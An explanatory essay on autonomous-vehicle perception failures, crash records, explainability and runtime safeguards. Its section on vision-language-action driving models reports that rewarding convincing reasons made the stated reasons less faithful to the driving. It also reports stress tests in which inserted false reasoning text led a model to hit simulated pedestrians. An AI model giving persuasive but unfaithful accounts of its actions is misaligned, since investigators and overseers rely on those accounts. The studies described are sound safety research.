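The paper on *iPad* (2025), an end-to-end driving model, compares 20 stages of the model's training and finds that better open-loop collision scores went along with worse closed-loop driving, which is a reason for caution about open-loop scores. The paper suggests this happened because the other vehicles in the open-loop test follow their recorded paths and don't react to the car. The stages of one model differ less from each other than eight separate systems do, so a flaw in the score affects the ranking of the stages more.

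To improve safety, Liao and colleagues changed the training of SparseDrive, another end-to-end model, to penalize errors on the near side of an object more heavily. Its collision rate fell by nearly 30 percent. They designed both the training method and the safety score, so a test by another group on a system already in use would be stronger evidence.

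## Why it is hard to explain what the system saw

To calculate how a perception error affects braking, engineers have to know what the error was. After a crash, investigators have to work that out from whatever data the car saved. People call a system "explainable" when this succeeds, but the word mixes three questions:

- What did the system record about the scene and its own plans?
- Why did the network turn that sensor data into that output?
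- Does the explanation help anyone predict or prevent the next failure?

A company can have excellent records and still not know why its network made a mistake. Even a convincing explanation of one crash may not help predict another.

### What the logs of a modular system contain

In a modular system, each stage passes its results to the next in a form that engineers chose, so people can read a log of those results. The NTSB used the labels and predicted paths in Uber's logs to trace the wrong predictions before the Tempe crash to one rule, which discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions whenever the system changed her label. Exponent similarly found that the Cruise taxi pulled over because of a misplaced lidar track.

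Even these logs don't show which features of the sensor data led the software to choose the label "vehicle", so the published data aren't enough to determine why it never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. Engineers can explain a hand-written rule, such as the one that discarded her tracking history, by reading the code, but a trained classifier has no such rule to read.

### What an end-to-end network leaves behind

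An end-to-end network also computes intermediate values, often millions for each image, and a computer could save them all. But nobody has assigned them meanings such as "pedestrian" or "moving left". A log may therefore contain the video, the car's speed and the chosen path, but no readable record of how the network chose that path.

Such a log is still useful if it includes the full sensor data and the exact software version, because engineers can run the network again on the same input. They can then erase the pedestrian from the images and check whether the path changes. Replaying some models exactly requires more data. Nvidia's driving model, described in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), forms each path by gradually refining random numbers, so engineers would also need the starting numbers.

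A car can store a short clip from its cameras without much trouble, but it can't easily keep everything they record. Eight cameras that each take ten 2-megapixel images a second, at 1.5 bytes per pixel, produce 240 megabytes a second before compression. That adds up to about 7 gigabytes in thirty seconds and 864 gigabytes in an hour. If the car saves only certain clips and a near miss doesn't trigger a recording, the evidence is lost.

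Developers can add readable outputs to an end-to-end network. They usually attach small extra networks, called heads, and train them to produce boxes around people and vehicles, lane lines, or a grid of the occupied space around the car. How much a head explains depends on where it sits. Let z stand for the values the network computes from the images. In a parallel design, the objects and the path both come from z:

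objects = g(z), path = h(z)

A box around a pedestrian then shows that z contained information about her, but h may have ignored it. In a serial design, the path comes from the objects:

path = h(g(z))

When the planner receives only the object list, the list accurately records the information the planner had. But the planner misses anything the list leaves out, such as a person's turned head.

### Heat maps over the image

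A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected a network's output. The simplest kind takes an output y, such as the steering angle, and the brightness xᵢ of each pixel, and computes

sᵢ = |∂y/∂xᵢ|

The gradient of the steering angle with respect to pixel i measures how much the angle would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel. Grad-CAM, another common method, uses a late layer of the network, whose output is many coarse grids that each respond to some pattern. It weights each grid by its average gradient, adds the grids up and keeps the positive values. The result is a blurry patch over the regions that raised the output.

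Gradient-based saliency maps, which show how much a slight change to each pixel would affect the network's output, can mislead. If the network already commands full braking for a pedestrian, slightly changing her pixels may make no difference, so she barely appears on the map even though she is the reason for braking. A more direct method is to cover one patch of the image at a time and measure how much the output changes, but the network has to run again for each patch.

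In 2017, Nvidia engineers tested a heat map on PilotNet, an early end-to-end steering network. Shifting only the highlighted pixels sideways changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting only the background had much less effect. The highlighted pixels therefore contained most of what the network used for steering.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, published in 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues took a trained image classifier and replaced its weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change too. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed when the later layers became random. They mostly traced the outlines of objects,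 much as a simple edge detector would. To a person checking the system, a crisp outline of a pedestrian looks like proof that the network recognised her, but guided backpropagation could produce one for a network that had lost most of its training.

In 2021, Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued that the test's result depends partly on the task, so a method can fail for reasons unrelated to its quality. In 2024, Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a family of popular methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds when its input changes. Tests like Nvidia's avoid this problem because they change the input and measure the response. But even an accurate map shows only where the network responded, so highlighting a pedestrian doesn't reveal whether the network treated her as a person or a shadow.

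### Driving models that give reasons in words

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and outputs both text and a path. Alpamayo-R1 first generates a short reason, such as slowing down for a red light, and then uses the reason, the images and the car's recent motion to compute a path for about the next six seconds. If the path actually depends on the reason, the text is a step between the images and the path that people can read.

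Nvidia trained the model on 700,000 video clips with written reasons for the driver's decisions. An annotator, usually a general-purpose AI model and sometimes a person, first lists what was visible in the two seconds before the decision, then writes a reason that mentions only those things, so that the reason can't cite something the driver didn't yet know. The reasons are still reconstructions and may differ from what the driver was thinking.

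According to *Alpamayo-R1*, training with reasons also improved the driving. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the car left the road in 11 percent of cases, compared with 17 percent for a version without reasons. Generating the text takes 70 of the model's 99 milliseconds per decision. At 20 m/s, the car travels 1.4 metres in those 70 milliseconds, which is a small drawback if the reasons help.

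Making the model's reasons sound better did not make them more accurate about the car's driving. Nvidia trained a small version of the model further with different rewards. Another AI model graded the reasons, and a set of rules checked whether each path matched its reason.

| Training | Quality of reasons (0 to 5) | Match between reason and path (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human driving and written reasons | 3.1 | 0.62 |
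| With an added reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 |
| With added rewards for good reasons and for matching | 4.5 | 0.85 |

Rewarding good reasons alone made the text more convincing but less accurate about the path. Rewarding the match between text and path corrected this, but with a score of 0.85, roughly one path in seven still failed the check.

### Whether the reasons steer the car

The reason a self-driving model gives for its path can match the path without having caused it. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that in some designs, the text and the path both come from the same visual features, and the path doesn't depend on the text. Developers build models this way partly because generating long text is too slow for real-time driving. Such a model may output "turn left" and turn left, but it would have turned left whatever the text was. To test whether the text affects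 the path, researchers change the text and measure whether the path changes to match.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested how four models responded to changes in their written reasoning. They reversed decisions in the text, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras. In Alpamayo-1.5, the successor to Alpamayo-R1, rewriting the decision moved the path by an average of 0.64 metres, about a fifth of the 3.28 metres for blank cameras. AutoVLA and ORION generally reacted more when the text was missing or meaningless than when its meaning changed.

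The team also edited the camera images to erase objects that the models had cited as reasons, such as a stopped truck. The new text no longer mentioned the missing object, but the path didn't always match the new decision. In one case, the text changed from nudging right to nudging left while the path stayed about the same.

Without any changes to the text or images, AutoVLA's path ended on the side named in its text in 187 of 202 cases. Alpamayo-1.5's did so in 71 of 155, which is no better than chance. The test probably understates how well Alpamayo-1.5's text matches its path. A car that moves slightly left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right of where it was heading, so the test would count a correct reason as wrong. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) shows that an ordinary curve can look like a lane change unless the software compares the path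 with the lane. AutoVLA's left and right paths typically ended 7 metres apart, which suggests real turns, and those are easy to score. Yet on the same set of scenes, rewriting AutoVLA's decision moved its path by only 0.2 metres, so its text described the path well but had little influence on it.

ORION is a more extreme example. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested it in a simulator at Uber and found that its text matched its actions better than the text of two Alpamayo models matched theirs. They then took a text that had accompanied braking and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road.

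| Inserted text | Average change in predicted distance over 3 seconds |
|---|---|
| The original text | 0.44 m shorter |
| The same words in random order | 0.43 m shorter |
| The word "depicts", repeated | 0.85 m shorter |

The text did affect the path, but its meaning didn't matter.

In Alpamayo-1.5, the meaning of the text did affect the driving. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted text about a car in the way on an empty road, the model drove 20 metres less than usual in about six seconds. They also placed obstacles in the simulation and inserted the false statement that the road was clear. The model then hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four. It still stopped for a stationary car, and without the false text it stopped every time. So when the text affects the driving, a wrong reason can cause a crash, just as a wrong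 label can in a modular system.

These effects would probably be smaller on a real road, because Nvidia trained Alpamayo on real footage and the simulator's images were unfamiliar. In *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), contradictory reasons left Alpamayo-1.5's path unchanged, but that test used a single scene. Both results could hold if the text matters more when the images are unfamiliar or the hazard is hard to see. The text would then have the most influence when it is most likely to be wrong.

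Other tests compare a model's grasp of the scene with its driving. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models questions such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. The accuracy of the answers was almost unrelated to the accuracy of the paths (correlation −0.1). Thirteen models is a small sample, but an earlier training experiment, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), had a similar result. Removing the written reasons barely changed the planning scores, while removing information about the car's own motion and route cut them sharply.

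A mismatch between the stated reason and the path may still be a useful warning. Yu and colleagues examined 150 outputs from Alpamayo-1.5 and judged a third of the reasons unreliable, mostly because the images didn't support them. In the other 100 outputs, 26 paths did not match the stated reason. Seven of those 26 were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A perfect mismatch detector would have caught seven of the nine unsafe paths but also flagged 19 safe ones. The unreliable reasons would also have had to be filtered out first, which the researchers did by hand.

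### What recorders must store

Most new cars have an event data recorder, a device that saves a few seconds of data around a crash. US rules don't require one, but they specify what it must store, including speed, accelerator position and whether the driver was braking. For years, the minimum was five seconds before the crash, sampled twice a second. In December 2024, NHTSA adopted a rule that extends this to 20 seconds at ten samples a second, with a compliance date originally set for September 2027.

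More samples help reconstruct how the car moved, but neither version requires the recorder to store whether driver assistance was on, let alone what the car detected. A recorder that only met these rules would have shown that the Uber car barely slowed before hitting Herzberg, but not how the system's label for her changed.

A UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires a log of when the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over or began an emergency manoeuvre. The log helps establish whether the driver or the system was in control, but not what the system detected. California requires approved autonomous vehicles to store sensor data from at least the last 30 seconds before a collision. That is close to the data needed to replay how the system processed the scene, but outsiders would also need the company's software.

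### Crashes that are hard to find and records that are hard to read

Even when the data exists, someone has to find the relevant crashes. During NHTSA's first investigation of FSD in poor visibility, Tesla described "internal data and labeling limitations" that prevented it from identifying and analysing crashes with the system uniformly. NHTSA doesn't describe the limitations in detail, but missing labels can hide cases. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a company labels FSD use in 80 percent of the crashes that involved it, and fog in 70 percent of the crashes that happened in fog. If the missing labels are unrelated, a search for both labels finds only 56 percent of the FSD crashes in fog. NHTSA is also investigating long delays in Tesla's crash reports, according to Jalopnik.

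The public sees even less. A standing order from NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes that involve driver assistance or automated driving, but they can ask the agency to keep confidential the software version, the written account of the crash and whether the system was within its operational design domain. Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, but outsiders need this information to judge whether perception contributed to a crash.

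On 22 August 2026, a Tesla in Vineland, New Jersey, left the road, crossed the grass median and hit an SUV head-on, killing its driver, Phillip Eastman. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control, and news reports did not mention driver assistance. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, matched the crash to a redacted report in which Tesla listed the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged".

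That entry doesn't show that driver assistance was on when the car left the road, because the order covers any crash in which it was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. If it was on, the cause could still have been a perception error, a planning error or something the driver did. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further cases from the same federal records. Such matches can show that driver assistance may have played a role the public didn't know about, but they can't show what the system detected.

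### Explanation or tested behaviour

The repair of Uber's software is good evidence that explanations matter. Without the labels and predicted paths, investigators would have known only that the car braked too late, and Uber might have improved the brakes without fixing the tracking fault. Explanations also help assign responsibility. In the Austin school bus case, the recorded question and the agent's "No" showed that a human had given the wrong answer.

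This view also has some experimental support. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasons that improve driving from faithful reasons, which reflect how the model reached its decision. They rewarded a model for basing its reasons on the images and keeping each step consistent with the next. On artificially edited scenes with rare events, the model was 1.6 times as responsive as a leading model. The gain may not carry over to real roads, and passing their consistency checks doesn't prove that a reason caused the action, as they acknowledge.

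Others put more trust in tested behaviour. The philosopher Alex John London argued this about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and careful trials were a better guide than theories about its mechanism. Foutter and colleagues' own comparison of two versions of Alpamayo on 200 scenes offers similar evidence about driving. Extra training often improved the path even when the reason stayed the same or got worse.

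A plausible explanation can also be incomplete or wrong. Waymo named two causes for its cars entering closed freeway lanes and changed its software to address both, but the cars kept entering them. ORION's text usually matched what the car did, so it would probably have convinced an investigator, but scrambling its words did not change the path.

Testing is also limited because engineers test only the situations they think of. Cruise's engineers had not prepared for another car throwing a pedestrian into the taxi's lane, and a record of good driving on ordinary trips would not have revealed the problem. In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposed a third option, building models that people can understand from the start instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. For a car, that would mean something like the serial design, which loses detail.

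Accountability seems to depend more on records than on understanding the network. With saved sensor data, the software version and the system's status, investigators can establish who or what was driving, and an independent expert can rerun the event. Courts can also assign liability without a full explanation. Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, a court can presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

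Engineers need to know the cause of a failure to repair it, and they can test a proposed cause much as they test driving. If they think glare hid a van, they can remove the glare from the recording and check whether the car brakes. They can then add the same glare to other recordings and check whether the car fails to detect other vehicles. If it brakes in the first test and fails to detect vehicles in the second, the explanation is worth acting on. An explanation the car generated just before the crash has not been tested this way, even if it sounds sensible.

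## Safeguards between perception and control

Engineers can repair a perception fault once they know its cause, but a car also needs protection against faults nobody has found yet. Redundant sensors, measures of uncertainty, separate checks on the perception output and fixed limits on the car's motion can keep a wrong estimate from reaching the brakes, though each stops only some errors.

### When two sensors miss the same object

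Suppose a car detects objects through two separate channels, a camera and a radar, and each misses one object in a thousand. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same object once in a million. But if 10 percent of each channel's misses have causes that make both channels miss the same object, they both miss about one object in 10,000, a hundred times as many.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give the general rule. If each channel has a small miss rate p, then

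P(both miss) ≈ ρp + p²

where ρ is the correlation between the misses, from 0 for unrelated misses to 1 for misses that always coincide. The table uses a miss rate of one in a thousand.

| Correlation | Objects that both channels miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 1,700 |

At a correlation of 0.6, adding the second channel cuts missed objects by less than half. Even at 0.1, making both channels ten times as reliable makes the pair only about ten times as reliable, instead of the hundred times it would be if the channels failed independently.

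Weather can impair different sensors at once, since fog weakens both a camera's image and a lidar's returns. A parked van can hide a child from every sensor on the car. Networks trained on the same recordings can miss the same situations, such as people pushing bicycles across a dark road.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts camera, lidar and radar faults into five groups: hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. Calibration faults are hard to guard against with redundant sensors because every sensor can work while the car combines their data incorrectly. Heat and vibration can shift a sensor's alignment. If a camera turns by one degree relative to the lidar, an object 40 metres away appears 0.7 metres to the side, and the car may register one person as two when it combines the data.

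Possenti and colleagues also released software that adds 94 kinds of fault to sensor recordings. Engineers could use it to measure how often two channels fail on the same frames, although the paper only shows examples of the altered data.

The best measurements of error correlation come from toy problems. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and tiny photographs. When both networks learned from the same images, their errors had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.74. Using separate training images lowered it to between 0.57 and 0.66, while using a different network design made almost no difference. Training could reduce the correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, worked better, but their errors were still far from independent.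 A camera and a radar differ far more than two views of a digit, so their errors may be less correlated, but the correlation has to be measured on the road.

### Whether redundancy can shorten testing

Independence would also make safety much easier to prove. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, aim for at most one dangerous sensing mistake in a billion hours of driving. Testing that directly would take more than a billion hours. The three authors, from the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, instead propose three separate subsystems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most p per hour, and reports a false one with probability at most p, the probability that the vote goes wrong is at most

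6cp²

where c limits how many times more often two subsystems fail together than independent ones would. With c at 1 and p at one in 100,000, the result is below one in a billion. Engineers could then test each subsystem for something like 100,000 hours.

The saving depends almost entirely on c. If the correlation is 0.1 at that error rate, c is about 10,000, which raises the limit to six in a million, 6,000 times the target. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

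Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue for a low c on the physical grounds that cameras and lidar make different kinds of mistakes in bad weather, with cameras tending to miss objects and lidar tending to report false ones. This is plausible at short range, but in dense fog so little of the lidar signal returns from a distant vehicle that both sensors can miss it.

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues against merging camera, radar and lidar into a single estimate, because mud on the camera lens can then spoil the estimate even when the other two sensors work normally. It recommends separate channels that can each support safe driving alone. These channels need a rule for when they disagree. A car that brakes when either of two channels detects something will miss less, but it will also brake for the false alarms of both. A majority vote reduces both missed detections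 and false alarms, but it requires a third channel.

*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) suggests judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers instead of by the number of sensors. By that standard, eight cameras provide little redundancy in fog.

### Confidence that matches reality

A planner can allow for possible errors if perception supplies an accurate estimate of its uncertainty. A detector is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90 percent of the objects it labels with 90 percent confidence have the right label. The braking rule in the Tempe case depends on such an estimate. An overconfident detector may assign a one-in-a-million probability to a hazard that is real one time in a hundred, and the car may then fail to brake when it should.

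Modern networks tend to be overconfident. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Chuan Guo and colleagues showed that a simple correction called temperature scaling removes much of this overconfidence on familiar images. A network converts a raw score for each label into a probability, and temperature scaling divides the scores by a constant T before that conversion. If "pedestrian" scores 4 and "other" scores 1, the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 95 percent without scaling and 82 percent with T set to 2.

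Engineers choose T by comparing confidence with accuracy on a separate set of labelled images. The correction doesn't change which label ranks first, so it can't fix a wrong one. It is also tuned only to the conditions in those images. In the tests with artificial fog and blur described in the Tesla case, Ovadia and colleagues found that temperature scaling lost much of its benefit as the distortions grew stronger.

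### Answers with a stated coverage rate

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate. An engineer might take 999 recorded distance measurements for which the true distances are known, sort their errors by size and pick the 900th. If that error is 2 metres and the car later measures 40 metres, the software reports a range of 38 to 42 metres, and a cautious planner uses 38.

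The guarantee holds because, if the new measurement resembles the old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 among them. The chance that it is no larger than the 900th is therefore at least 90 percent. The method works for any network, however opaque, and can also return a set of labels, such as "pedestrian or bicycle", so that the planner can prepare for both.

High coverage takes a lot of data. A range that misses the true value only once in a million times needs at least 999,999 calibration measurements, and with that minimum number, its width depends on the largest error among them.

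The guarantee also weakens when driving conditions differ from those in the calibration data. In a hypothetical example, 95 percent of the calibration measurements come from clear weather and 5 percent from fog. The 2-metre margin covers 92 percent of the errors in clear weather and 52 percent of those in fog, or 90 percent overall. A car in fog gets only 52 percent coverage for as long as the fog lasts, and the method does not alert the planner that the 90 percent average no longer applies.

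Engineers can calibrate the uncertainty range separately for fog, if the car can recognise fog and they have enough foggy data. They can also widen the range whenever recent errors have been too large. A car can check some of its distance estimates against the more accurate measurements it makes as it gets closer, but it gets no such feedback about a pedestrian it never detects.

Basic conformal prediction also fails when the detector misses an object, because the software has no measurement to put a range around. A variant called conformal risk control sets the detection threshold so that the detector misses at most a chosen share of pedestrians on average. Lowering the threshold to catch more pedestrians produces more phantom objects. This guarantee also depends on the calibration data.

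### Unfamiliar inputs

If guarantees fail in unfamiliar conditions, the car needs to detect when it is in them. One method uses low confidence in the network's output as a warning sign. Others compare the network's internal values with those from its training images, or run several networks and check whether they disagree.

Methods for detecting unusual inputs catch many of them but also flag ordinary ones. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tested several methods on simulated street scenes with unusual objects. When the threshold was low enough to catch 95 percent of the pixels on those objects, the best method also flagged about a quarter of the ordinary pixels. Engineers can filter out isolated pixels, but braking for every remaining patch would be impractical.

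Unfamiliarity is also hard to define. In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on small photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how typical an image is. The models scored pictures of house numbers, which were not in the training data, as more typical than the animal and vehicle photographs.

These detectors miss errors on familiar-looking scenes. A flooded street can look like an ordinary wet one, and the Waymo in Austin had a school bus in view, a kind of vehicle it had surely encountered many times. Comparing networks has a related problem. Gottschalk and colleagues found that their two networks' errors coincided almost perfectly on the images where the networks were most confident. There were probably few such errors, but the comparison would have caught hardly any of them.

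### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor can catch some errors without analysing the image, by checking whether detected objects behave in physically possible ways. A truck 30 metres ahead cannot vanish between two frames unless something hides it, and a pedestrian cannot move 3 metres sideways in a tenth of a second. The monitor can also compare sensors and raise an alarm when lidar returns come from a space that the camera software reports as empty.

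Monitors that check perception over time have to react quickly. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped one. The tracker drops the stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. At ten frames a second, a monitor that waits until the tracker drops the car would have half a second left. A monitor works better if it reacts as the misses add up, while the tracker is still tracking an object that the detector no longer finds.

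Consistency checks can't catch an error that repeats across the frames or sensors being compared. If the detector never finds a pedestrian, comparing successive frames won't reveal the miss, and comparing sensors won't either if both miss her. When sensors disagree, the software also needs a way to decide which one is right, and Possenti and colleagues point out that fusion can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore studies disagreements between camera and lidar detectors object by object and relates them to each object's attributes. Software could use such patterns to decide which sensor to trust for, say, a small or distant object.

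### Braking for occupied space

A backup channel can be much simpler than the main perception system. It might take the lidar points above the road surface, check whether any lie in the car's path, and brake if they do. It doesn't need a trained classifier to label the object, so it shares fewer causes of failure with the main system.

Such a channel would have helped in Tempe. Herzberg was partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car was about 28 metres away. If the brakes had acted instantly, the car could have stopped in that distance by decelerating at 6.8 m/s², just within Uber's limit. Braking force takes time to build up, so the car would probably still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

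A check that brakes only for space that is already occupied starts braking late when someone walks in from the side. The Cruise taxi's check for occupied space triggered braking too late to matter. Such a check can brake earlier if it also tracks how occupied space moves, which doesn't require classifying the object either.

This safeguard can't detect floodwater or a closed lane, and steam can make it brake unnecessarily. If it ignores sparse point clouds to avoid this, it may also miss a person standing in smoke.

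### A minimum gap

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), introduced by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, limits the car's motion with rules that engineers can check mathematically. The rules cover following distance, cutting in, right of way and places with limited visibility. They also require the car to avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another.

For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum gap is

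d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at a until it responds and then brakes at only b, while the front car brakes at B.

For example, suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, one behind the other. The rear car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² (a) during its response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s² (b). The front car brakes at 8 m/s² (B). The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it brakes and 55.1 metres while braking, and the front car stops in 25 metres, so the minimum gap is 40.4 metres. If the gap shrinks below that, the rear car has to brake at 4 m/s² or harder once the response time is over.

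*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof that this rule prevents a collision if its assumptions hold, and derives runtime monitors from the formal model. The proof does not establish that the formula's inputs are correct. The table shows what happens if the rear car keeps what it believes is a 40.4-metre gap, one value is wrong, and the rest of the worst case occurs.

| Error | Speed at impact |
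|---|---|
| Real gap is 38.5 m, because the software overestimates distance by 5% | 3.9 m/s (14 km/h) |
| Front car is travelling at 18 m/s instead of 20 | 6.2 m/s (22 km/h) |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 6.3 m/s (23 km/h) |
| Rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² instead of 4 | 10.5 m/s (38 km/h) |

The rear car's braking matters most in this example, so a wrong friction estimate can invalidate the guarantee even when the car measures everything ahead correctly. If the software misses the front car, it can't calculate a gap.

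A small position error can put an object in the wrong lane. In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a car travels at 30 m/s with a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. If the vehicle is in the same lane, the car has to start braking at 3 m/s² immediately, but if the vehicle is beside the road, the car can carry on. An error of 5 metres, less than 3.5 percent of the distance, is enough to mistake one case for the other.

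How hard the front car is assumed to brake is partly a policy choice, because the rear car can't measure how good the front car's brakes are. If the rear car allowed for infinitely hard braking, it would have to treat every car ahead as stationary, and the gap in the example would grow to 65.4 metres. The RSS paper proposes that regulators set reasonable values.

RSS also defines safety in terms of responsibility, so a car can satisfy it and still be in a serious crash. According to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), a car that follows the rules is not responsible if another driver cuts in recklessly or a comet hits the road. A pedestrian thrown into the lane by another car might be a similar exception, although the car would still have to avoid the accident if it could.

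### States from which the car can stay safe

A car 25 metres from a stopped truck and travelling at 20 m/s has not hit anything. But if it can brake at no more than 7 m/s², it needs 28.6 metres to stop, so a collision is already unavoidable unless it can steer away. A control-invariant set leaves such states out. It contains only safe states, and for each of them there is at least one control action that keeps the car inside the set. For a car that can only brake, ignoring delays, the set is

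distance ≥ v²/(2b)

where b is the braking the car can achieve. A car that starts inside the set and always chooses a suitable action will never hit the truck. It has to know its true distance and speed to choose that action, though, and perception supplies only estimates.

A controller can allow for perception errors by assuming a limit on their size. *Robust Model Predictive Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles with Perception-based Observers* (2025) treats perception as a sensor whose noise stays within known bounds. It uses robust invariant sets, which are sets of states that the car never leaves as long as the noise stays within those bounds. For example, if distance errors never exceed 2 metres, the controller can leave an extra 2 metres of space. The assumption fails if perception misses a truck, because no reasonable bound covers an error that large.

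### Correcting perception while the car drives

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) try to learn a given perception system's errors and correct for them at run time. They record the system's outputs alongside the true states, then use these pairs to train a second network that takes an output and returns a range of true states that could have produced it.

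While the car drives, the method picks the riskiest of these states that is inside the control-invariant set, and the controller treats that state as the true one. If the software reports a vehicle at 30 metres but the true distance could be anywhere from 22 to 33 metres, the controller uses 22 metres.

Miao and colleagues prove that the car then stays safe under three main assumptions:

- The controller would keep the car safe if perception were perfect.
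- The true state is always among those the second network returns.
- An action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

The method was tested on simulated adaptive cruise control with lane keeping, using 54 combinations of road shape, weather and steering controller. All 54 were safe with perfect perception. With real detection software, the nine in clear weather stayed safe, but all 45 in rain and fog ended in a collision or a lane departure. The controllers already used the RSS formula for emergency braking, but it didn't make up for bad measurements, although it was never meant to prevent lane departures.

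The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe. The team attributes the other 12 failures to the true state falling outside the range the second network returned. On separate test data, the range contained the true state 91.2 percent of the time. At ten estimates a second, that would mean nearly one violation of the proof's assumption every second. Most violations evidently did no harm, but the guarantee no longer applies.

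Success also depended heavily on the steering controller. The method worked in all 15 unsafe scenarios with one controller, 12 with another and 6 with the third, so the results may not carry over to a car with a different controller. The team trained the second network on about three hours of simulated driving in 20 kinds of weather. The method also relies on experts to list the conditions that matter, and handling smoke or a dirty lens would require separate data for each.

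The correction can't restore information that perception has lost. If the software gives the same output for an empty road and for a road with a vehicle it has missed, the range of possible states includes both. Assuming the riskier one would make the car brake on every empty road.

### The cost of caution

A safeguard also has to let the car drive, since a car that never moves satisfies most safety rules. Miao and colleagues' correction lengthened the drive by an average of 2.8 percent compared with perfect perception in the 33 rescued scenarios. The increase was small, but the simulation had one vehicle ahead and no traffic behind. In one run, the correction also caused an unnecessarily strong steering movement where the road curved slightly more.

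The responses that RSS requires may be "quite harsh", because its rules put safety before comfort. Its gaps also limit how many cars a lane can carry. With cars 5 metres long travelling at 20 m/s, a lane carries about 1,590 cars an hour at the 40.4-metre gap from the example, and about 1,020 at the 65.4-metre gap for infinitely hard braking. Human drivers often follow more closely than this and will tend to move into the space, which forces the automated car to fall back again.

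False alarms add up across a fleet. In the earlier tracking example, a phantom object appeared once every 28 hours of driving. If each one caused a needless stop, a fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would make more than 1,000 such stops daily. Uber introduced action suppression to avoid that kind of braking.

Few measurements exist of how often cars brake needlessly on public roads. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into an estimated 416,000 Teslas after receiving 354 complaints in nine months about sudden braking with driver assistance on. A rate can't be calculated from these figures because many drivers never complain and the complaints don't include total miles driven.

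A safeguard can avoid unnecessary interventions by ignoring failures that don't affect the drive. According to *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), perception fails so often that a fallback manoeuvre for every detected failure would badly impair the car's driving. The paper's monitor first identifies the module that failed and then estimates how much the failure raises the risk of a bad outcome. An error in the perceived position of another car would cause no reaction if that car were on the far side of the road, but could trigger braking if it were in the self-driving car's own lane. The estimate still depends on the self-driving car's perception of the scene, so the monitor can wrongly dismiss a failure that matters.

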